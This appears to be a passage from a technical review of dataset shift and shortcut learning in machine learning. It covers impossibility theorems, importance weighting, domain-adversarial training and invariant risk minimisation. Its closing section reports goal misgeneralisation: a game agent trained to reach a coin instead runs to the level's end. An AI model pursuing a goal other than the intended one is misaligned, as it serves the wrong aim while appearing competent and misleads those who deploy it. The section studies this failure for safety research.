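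This is a small version of Ben-David's objection in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, where he called the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" without a limit on the possible labelling rules. With two yes-or-no features, a few exceptions to the shortcut are enough to identify the right rule. But photographs hardly ever repeat, so the waterbirds on land in the training set are evidence against relying on the background only if we assume that new photographs of waterbirds on land should get the same label. That assumption limits the possible rules, and it is not part of the covariate shift assumption. Not every limit would be enough, since restricting the rules to those that use a single feature would still leave both c and b.

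### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned the objection into mathematics. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and has to do nearly as well at test as the best classifier in some family. They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The inputs are similar. For every region on which two classifiers in the family disagree, take the difference between its training and test probabilities. Twice the largest difference, d, is small.
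- One classifier works in both places. The smallest possible sum of training and test error for a single classifier, λ, is small.

An earlier result had shown that for every classifier in the family

R_test(f) ≤ R_train(f) + λ + d

so the second and third assumptions are enough without the first. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If one is missing, then for any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies the remaining assumptions and gives the method a test error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

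In the example with two perfect features, the training and test inputs are not similar. If the family contains both "follow c" and "follow b", then λ is zero, because one of these rules is right on every input in both training and test. But the region where the two rules disagree has probability 0 in training and 1/2 at test, so d = 1, which is half its maximum.

Ben-David and colleagues used evenly spaced points on a line to show what happens when λ is large. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Each classifier is a single cut-off on the line. Every interval contains almost the same share of each set, so d is tiny, and covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both sets. A learner trained only on points labelled 0 cannot tell whether the points between them are labelled 0 or 1.

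These examples lack overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving each missing point a very small training probability would restore it without changing what the examples demonstrate. If the shortcut without exceptions instead failed once in a million training cases, all the weights would exist, but a sample of 10,000 would still have a 99% chance of containing no exception.

The same paper describes two tasks that look alike to the learner, though weighting succeeds in one and fails in the other. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. A classifier predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Without weighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, which predicts 0 for every test input. Weighting keeps only the training data between 0.9 and 1, so the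 weighted classifier predicts 1 for every test input. If the test labels are 1, as in training, weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero. If they are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. This failure involves a conditional shift, so it is a reason to distrust weights when the type of shift is unknown, but not when covariate shift is known to hold.

Later work found the problem hard even under much stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed that a small known family contains a perfect classifier for the test population. Even then, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, and the labelled sample can be about as small as in ordinary learning.

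### Why models use shortcuts they do not need

If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, why would a classifier use the shortcut? *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines this puzzle with the same four inputs. If the features take the values −1 and 1 and a linear classifier has the score αc + βb, the maximum-margin separator, which long training approaches, has α = 1 and β = 0. This separator ignores the shortcut however strong the correlation, so the example must be missing something. The paper identifies two mechanisms that can lead a classifier to use the shortcut.

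The first is slow convergence. With the loss e^(−m) and very small steps from zero, the margins after training time t are ln(1 + 1.9t) where the features agree and ln(1 + 0.1t) where they disagree. The weight α is half the sum of these margins and β is half their difference, so β/α is 0.84 at t = 1, 0.37 at t = 100 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. Soudry and colleagues described this slow convergence, and Nagarajan and colleagues proved that it is even slower when the shortcut's correlation with the label is stronger. The classifier is right on all four inputs because β is smaller than α. But if the shortcut appears ten times as strongly at test, even the classifier at t = 1,000,000 is wrong wherever the features disagree.

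Importance weights fix this particular problem. A weight of 0.53 on each agreeing case and 10 on each disagreeing case gives the two groups equal influence, so β stays at zero throughout. An experiment with neural networks fits this analysis. Nagarajan and colleagues added an artificial shortcut to images, then duplicated the images that followed it until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The duplicates contained nothing new, yet networks trained with them were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

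The second mechanism persists however long training lasts. In real images the core feature consists of many numbers, and a classifier needs larger parameters to fit more examples with them. It can keep its parameters smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and the core feature only for the exceptions. Let r be the size of the parameters that fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size of those that fit everything. In the simplest version of the set-up, the maximum-margin separator puts a weight of at least 1 − 2√r on the shortcut, and importance weights do not change r. If r is 0.04, the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then reduces the margin by at least 1.2, so an example that had a margin of 1 is misclassified.

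Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a model can do worse than chance on test data even with fewer parameters than training examples. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs: a core feature that perfectly predicted the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched 90% of the labels, and 298 noise inputs. In the test data, the shortcut matched only 10% of the labels. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of test examples.

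Because of its scale, the shortcut needs only a small weight, and a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The model gets the exceptions right in training by memorising their noise, which is useless on new cases. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin separator depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if there are few exceptions, many noise inputs and a large enough shortcut. Both features are available and the shift is a pure covariate shift with importance weights of 0.11 and 9, yet they note that weighting eventually leads to the same separator.

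Their remedy is to change the loss. A model that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, but a model that relies on the shortcut gives the exceptions smaller margins. They proved that in the linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all the training data uses only the core feature. Several losses encourage equal margins, for example by adding a penalty on the squared score. The table gives worst-group accuracy for that penalty and for Just Train Twice, which trains one model to find likely exceptions and gives them more weight when training a second. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

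| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuned with group labels* | | | |
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Penalty on the squared score | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| *Tuned without group labels* | | | |
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Penalty on the squared score | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

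Each figure averages only two runs, and considerable error remains with the penalty. The penalty's advantage is clearest without group labels, which are usually missing when nobody has identified the shortcut. The results of ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on parameters. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing and so have a similar effect to their losses. The 2025 paper on large learning rates also found that they make models more robust to shortcuts.

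Theoretical work in 2026 has concentrated on the order in which networks learn features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of wide networks, a strong and frequent shortcut is at first learned faster than the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the shortcut is linear but the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can express. The shortcut competes with the true rule during training and eventually suppresses it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data and finds that the damage is spread over all layers. Shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly lose the core feature, so no single layer is right to repair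 in every network.

### More data or more environments?

Whether the core feature is perfect or noisy also determines which remedies can work. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), using coloured images of handwritten digits and the task of telling digits below five from the rest. Colour matched the label in 90% of one training set, 80% of a second and 10% of the test set. In one version, the digit determined the label and the researchers created the correlation by selecting images, which is a covariate shift. In the other, they flipped a quarter of the labels, then matched the colour to the resulting labels, which is a conditional shift. They compared ordinary training on the pooled data with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training set. The table shows test error.

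| Training images | Clean labels, ordinary | Clean labels, invariant | Noisy labels, ordinary | Noisy labels, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% |

With clean labels, more data nearly eliminated the reliance on colour, and the invariance method had no consistent advantage. More data barely improved ordinary training when the labels were noisy, because colour predicted the training labels better than digit shape did. The invariance method came within eight points of the 25% error that a classifier that read every digit correctly would have.

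The first result is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires the number of noise inputs to grow at least in proportion to the number of exceptions. A larger sample contains more exceptions, and if the number of inputs is fixed, eventually the model cannot memorise them all.

A follow-up, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), explains why invariance helps little when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In the example with four inputs, any classifier that gives c a positive weight larger than the size of b's weight makes no mistakes in any training set, so all such classifiers pass the invariance test, and adding more training sets eliminates none of them. The paper proves that adding a limit on how much information the model keeps about its input can help. But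 no method can guarantee success for linear classification if the core features may take values at test that they never took in training.

### Does the framing explain shortcuts or miss them?

A shortcut does no harm until its relation to the label changes, and such a change is a dataset shift by definition. Defenders of the framing can add that it separates problems that need different remedies. If the core feature is noisy, input weights cannot help, and someone has to find out which relation is stable. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut has exceptions, weighted validation exposes the shortcut, and more data can reduce a model's reliance on it. If the shortcut has no exceptions, only new data or outside knowledge can show which feature to rely on. The framing also explains why the model learned the shortcut in the noisy case, since following it was the best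 rule for the training distribution.

The objection to this framing is that it compares two distributions and leaves out the model. When both features predict the label perfectly in training, a model that follows c and a model that follows b have the same training accuracy and face the same shift, but one loses no accuracy and the other loses 50 points. When Puli and colleagues kept the shift fixed and changed only the loss, the linear model went from worse than chance to nearly perfect. The shift therefore cannot explain why the model trained with the original loss relied on the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that a formal definition should include both the model's mistaken reliance on the feature and the feature's failure under shift.

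This objection is convincing for perfect core features, the only case for which Puli and colleagues make it. It is much weaker for noisy ones, where the shortcut does improve predictions in training and a better optimiser would only find it sooner. A few labelling errors can make a perfect core feature noisy. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people have perfect core features, but they note that someone labelling a blurred photograph may go by the background. Suppose this happens often enough that c matches only 98% of the recorded labels, while b still matches 95% in training and 50% at test, and that c and b are independent given the recorded label. The probability of label 1 when c = 1 and b = 0 is then 0.72 in training and 0.98 at test, so a 2% rate of labelling errors has turned a covariate shift into a conditional one.

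## How far did this framing ask which features a model uses?

Most methods for dataset shift do not take the model into account. Importance weights, for example, depend only on the two input distributions, so they are the same whichever features a model relies on. But Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, who named the problem, did think about features. In the preface to the 2009 volume, they listed three recurrent themes: the complexity of the model, new forms of weighting, and whether one can find projections of the data (reduced or transformed sets of features) that make training and test data more alike and still predict the label.

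### Which properties carry over to new cases?

In that volume, the philosopher David Corfield asked what about a property lets us expect a pattern to continue at other times and places. Suppose the top left pixel of an image makes no difference to which digit it shows, but is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. Weighting on this pixel would give training images where it is dark a weight of 0.25 and the others a weight of 4, which cuts the effective sample size of 1,000 training images to about 308 for no benefit. Most people would ignore the pixel, but Corfield pointed out that the numbers alone don't justify this. Someone who saw the same figures in columns with meaningless names would be much less confident, because the confidence comes from background knowledge.

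People usually apply their knowledge of which features are relevant before any learning begins, when they choose what to record. Someone who wants to predict running speed records age, height and weight, but not fingerprint patterns. If we counted the time and place of observation as inputs, every prediction about the future would involve a covariate shift.

Corfield connected this to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. A stone is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds found later. They are like a core feature and a shortcut that has no exceptions in training. If "green" looks like the simpler rule, that is only because we start from green and blue; someone who grew up with "grue"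 and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

Goodman answered that "green" has become established in the language through its use in successful predictions. Corfield thought more was involved, because there is no conceivable connection in mineralogy or optics between a stone's colour and the date when somebody first sees it.

Corfield's most specific suggestion was that if some inputs are direct causes, or "parents", of the label, we have more reason to trust a classifier built on them when the distribution of the other variables changes. Later work on invariance developed the same idea, but Corfield gave no method for finding the parents. The advice also wouldn't help a spam filter, because the sender's purpose causes the wording of an email, not the other way round. He ended by asking whether researchers would keep coding background knowledge by hand or find ways to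 learn it.

### Training against an adversary that deletes features

In the same volume, Amir Globerson and three co-authors presented a method that deals with features directly. They wanted a classifier that would still work if some of the features it relied on disappeared. They started with the linear support vector machine, which has a score w·x, labels +1 and −1, and the loss max(0, 1 − y w·x). They imagined an adversary that can set any K features of each example to zero.

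Feature j contributes y wⱼxⱼ to the margin, so the adversary does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, then

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y w·x + s)

Suppose three features contribute 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to an example's margin, so the margin is 2 and the ordinary loss is zero. With K = 1, the adversary deletes the first feature, leaving a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. If four features contributed 0.5 each, the margin would again be 2, but deleting one would leave 1.5 and the loss would stay at zero. Training on the worst-case loss therefore favours classifiers that spread their reliance over many features. The problem remains convex, so an algorithm can find the best weights without trying every deletion.

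In a synthetic test by Globerson and colleagues, each example had 20 features. The rule that generated the labels gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. They set the first feature to zero in some of the test examples. The more often they did so, the more errors the ordinary machine made, while the error of the new method with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

They also trained both methods on pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 examples of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The new method lost less accuracy. The pixels deleted by its imaginary adversary also showed which ones mattered most to the classifier. When the adversary could delete 50 pixels from a "five", it removed those whose absence made the image look like a "three".

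The most realistic test used 4,000 training emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others. Here the researchers deleted nothing themselves.

| | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| Trained against deletion of 14 features | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The new method made 41% fewer errors. This is a large gain, but it comes from one dataset and a comparison with one simple method. The researchers chose K on separate tuning data and advised setting it to zero where deletion brings no benefit.

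The method limits reliance on any small set of features but cannot distinguish shortcuts from core features. The feature that disappeared in the synthetic test was part of the true rule, and the method would have treated a misleading feature the same way. Deleting K pixels also might not remove a shortcut spread over many inputs, such as the background of a photograph.

### A bound with three terms

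Domain adaptation took up the volume's third theme, the search for features that make training and test data alike. Its main theoretical result is the bound behind Ben-David's impossibility theorems. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it in a slightly tighter form than the one given earlier. For yes-or-no labels and every classifier f in a family,

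R_test(f) ≤ R_train(f) + d/2 + λ

As before, d measures how far the training and test inputs differ, and λ is the sum of the training and test errors of the best single classifier, f*. The proof takes three steps.

1. At test, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree. So R_test(f) is at most R_test(f*) plus the test probability that they disagree.
2. By the definition of d, that probability is at most d/2 more than the training probability that they disagree.
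3. In training, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that probability is at most R_train(f) + R_train(f*). Adding the terms gives the bound.

The training error comes from labelled data. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, the divergence between the training and test inputs, by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Measuring λ, the combined error of the best single classifier on both distributions, requires test labels. Ben-David and colleagues did not assume covariate shift and needed only some classifier that works well on both distributions.

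In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues applied an earlier version of the bound to a representation, meaning a function that turns the original inputs into new features. They concluded that a good representation should make both the training error and the distance between the two sets of inputs small. They tested this on a program that learned to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the Wall Street Journal, and then had to label biomedical abstracts.

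They compared three representations. The first kept the original three million yes-or-no features, and the second mixed them at random into 200. The third, structural correspondence learning, picks features common in both kinds of text and describes the other features by how often they occur with those. Corfield used this method as an example of coded background knowledge. A word that follows "a" and precedes "required by" is probably a noun, whether the text is about finance or medicine.

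| Representation | Training loss | Distance between the two kinds of text (maximum 2) | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random mixture | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

A distance of 1.796 means that a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time, while 0.211 means it was right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The random mixture made the two kinds of text nearly as similar, but did so by destroying information that the task needed. Three representations can illustrate this trade-off, but they are too few to establish how well the bound predicts error in general.

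### Learning features that hide the difference

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned the bound into a training method, DANN, which Cai and colleagues later tested on satellite images. One part of the network computes features, a second uses them to predict the label, and a third uses them to predict whether the input came from the training or the test set. The second and third parts each learn to minimise their own error, while the first learns to minimise the label predictor's error and maximise the third part's. A "gradient reversal" layer between the first and third parts leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the third part's gradient on the backward pass.

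Like importance weighting, the method needs labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, but it changes the features themselves rather than how much each example counts. Ganin and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on product reviews and on a standard set of office photographs.

Low training error and matching feature distributions are not enough to identify the right feature. In the earlier example, the noisy core feature c agrees with 80% of the labels in both training and test, while the shortcut b agrees with 90% in training and 10% at test. Each feature is 1 in half of all cases in both sets, so a representation that keeps only c or only b has the same distribution in training and test. The method should prefer b because it has the lower training error, but following b is wrong 90% of the time at test. This difference between the features appears only in λ,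 which is 0.4 for c and 1 for b.

### When matching raises the error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that matching can do harm even when one classifier labels every training and test input correctly. In their example, the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and the test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" labels all of these inputs correctly.

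Suppose we now move the training inputs up by 1 and the test inputs down by 1. Both are then uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But the training labels are 1 in the upper half and the test labels are 1 in the lower half. Any prediction at any point is therefore right in one set and wrong in the other, so the two errors always add up to 100%, and lowering the training error raises the test error. Matching the inputs has reduced d to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1.

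*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same general point that λ is unobserved and may increase as a method matches the features. Ben-David had pointed out a related problem in his chapter for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Even if covariate shift holds for the original inputs, it may not hold for the new features. In the example above, one rule labels all the original inputs, but after the move the same feature value has opposite labels in the training and test data.

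Matching also causes errors when the share of each label changes. Suppose half of the training mail is spam but only 20% of the test mail is. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, a filter that uses them must flag the same share of mail in both. Its error rate on each set is at least the gap between the share it flags and the share that is spam, so its training and test error rates must add up to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching, but it gives only about 3.7% here. They noted that their bound was not always the tightest.

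They then trained DANN on four pairs drawn from three collections of digit images. Accuracy on the test collection rose within ten iterations, then gradually fell while training accuracy kept rising. The collections differ in how common each digit is, so the result is consistent with the theorem, although other differences may have contributed. DANN had also brought no overall gain on Cai and colleagues' satellite images.

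### Why most of the work passed over features

Economists had asked which variables belong in an equation, and Heckman had warned about variables that only seem to matter. Much of this concern disappeared when Zadrozny and others brought the problem to machine learning, where the goal was accurate prediction.

Contributors to the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues described three features of their work that help to explain the omission, though they did not offer them as explanations:

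- People had usually chosen the inputs by hand. Corfield said so, and observed that this choice is already a projection. It is an inference that researchers therefore saw little need to question the inputs again. The inference is weaker for text and images, where a model receives thousands of words or pixels that nobody has checked one by one.
- The goal was a low average loss on one test population. Storkey defined dataset shift as the case of two settings with no labels in the second, and Kanamori and Shimodaira judged an estimate by its expected loss under the test distribution. It follows from this definition that two models with the same average loss are equally good, whatever features they use.
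- Kanamori and Shimodaira wrote that in regression the interest lies in estimating p(y|x). If two models give the same probabilities at every input, this standard cannot distinguish them. That researchers lost interest in features for this reason is again an inference.

The second reason seems the strongest because it concerns the methods' purpose. If a bank knows which applicants it will score next year, it can measure or estimate the model's loss on them without knowing why the model works. Which features the model uses matters more when nobody knows which population comes next. A lending model that relies on postcodes may do well in every city where it has been tested, but badly in a new city where postcodes have a different relationship to repayment.

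### Comparing several training sets

In 2011 the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to guess which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Bickel and colleagues had used the same kind of classifier to calculate weights, but Torralba and Efros used it to find out what was peculiar about each collection. One, for instance, mostly showed cars from the side, while another had unusually many racing cars. They also found that models trained on one collection generally did worse on the others, even when recognising the same kind of object.

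In 2012, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues added causation to the account. They assumed that the process that produces a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If x causes y, a change in p(x) should then not change p(y|x), and extra unlabelled inputs should not help in learning p(y|x). If y causes x, unlabelled inputs may help. Researchers could therefore use the direction of the arrows in Storkey's diagrams to predict which methods would work.

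In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published a method to look for the inputs that directly cause the label. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions. The method tests every subset of the inputs and keeps those whose relation to the label appears to be the same in every environment. Inputs that belong to all the remaining subsets are, with high probability, direct causes of the label, provided the mechanism that produces the label is the same in every environment. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, and the inputs must be plausible causes, which single pixels are not.

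Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to extend the idea to images. Their example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly in green pastures, then fails on cows on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is not a stable clue. Researchers usually shuffle such collections together, which destroys this evidence. Storkey had preferred several training sets to one for a similar reason.

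A small regression problem shows how this works. The input x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂:

x₁ has variance σ²

y = x₁ + noise of variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise of variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best linear rule in each.

| Inputs used | Rule when σ² = 10 | Rule when σ² = 20 | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ | 10 and 20 |
| x₂ | 0.95x₂ | 0.98x₂ | 0.95 and 0.98 |
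| Both | 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂ | 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on the cause is the same in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate in training, so ordinary training on the pooled data produces a model that relies almost entirely on x₂. Weighting the environments differently doesn't help, because every weighting gives x₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst error across environments is equivalent to one of these weightings. Matching feature distributions fails too, since x₁ varies more in one environment than in the other. The 2016 method also fails, because it requires the errors around the right rule to have the same distribution in every environment.

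Invariant risk minimisation looks instead for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version multiplies the model's predictions f by a number w and checks whether changing w from 1 would reduce the risk Rₑ in any environment e:

minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(f) + μ [slope of Rₑ(w f) at w = 1]² }

The number μ sets the strength of the penalty. Only two linear rules in the example have zero penalty in both environments. One is the causal rule, which predicts x₁. The other always predicts zero, which is stable but useless. The causal rule has the lower error, so a large enough μ leads to it.

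### How invariant methods perform

The example also shows that the causal rule, though stable, can predict worse than a rule that uses the "wrong" feature, even when that feature shifts. Suppose someone applies the two-input rule for σ² = 10 to test data in which x₂ is too high by a constant m. The squared error is then about 0.91 + 0.83m². The causal rule's error is 10, so it predicts better only if m is greater than about 3.3, which is more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in x₂.

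This may help explain why invariant methods have often been disappointing on real data. Invariance helped greatly with the coloured digits when the labels were noisy, but the relationship between colour and label reversed at test, and few natural shifts are so extreme. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed invariant risk minimisation, compared it and other methods on seven sets of images. They tuned every method the same way, and none did clearly better on average than careful ordinary training.

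Also in 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues found another reason for caution, this time a theoretical one. In the linear model they studied, the method is sure to discard the unstable features only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Photographs could contain hundreds of such features, while researchers often have fewer than ten environments.

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested Corfield's suggestion almost directly in 2024. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and other fields, and used background knowledge to pick the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome. In every task, models that used all the inputs were more accurate in new places than models restricted to the causes, and their accuracy dropped no more from the original places to the new ones. The result does not refute the theory, because the causes were chosen by judgement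 and real datasets leave many causes out. But it shows that choosing features for their causal role is generally a poor way to make models accurate on data of this kind.

Worst-case methods were also disappointing in the 2025 tests on tabular data by Wang, Liu and colleagues. The case for invariance is therefore strongest when someone has specific reasons to expect a useful feature to reverse or disappear, and can supply data from environments where its relation to the label already varies.

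### The framing in AI safety

AI safety researchers adopted the statistical account of shift in the 2010s. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published a list of practical research problems in AI safety, including robustness when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. Their example was a cleaning robot that learns its methods in an office and might use them dangerously in a factory. One approach they described was to assume covariate shift and use importance weighting, but they warned that the weights vary enormously unless the training and test distributions are close. Another was to use a correctly specified model, which needs no weights, and they hoped that very flexible models might come close to one.

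Amodei and colleagues applied Shimodaira's analysis to a new worry, which was mostly that a system would make bad predictions in unfamiliar conditions, perhaps with great confidence. They also discussed approaches that model only part of the data's distribution, including some from econometrics and causal inference, so they did not rely on covariate shift alone.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a different kind of failure in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game in which it had to run past obstacles to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

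The end of the level was a shortcut without exceptions in training. The reward for touching the coin stayed the same and only the layouts changed, so this resembles a covariate shift without overlap. The training data supported "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well, as with green and grue. The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, just as a few exceptions can expose a shortcut in a classifier.

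The average reward does not distinguish this failure from ordinary incompetence. Two agents could each collect the coin in 40% of the altered levels. In the remaining 60%, one falls into pits and the other runs smoothly past the coin. They face the same shift and earn the same average reward, but the first needs more practice with pits, while the second needs training on levels where the coin and the end of the level are in different places. Telling them apart requires looking at what each agent does when it fails.
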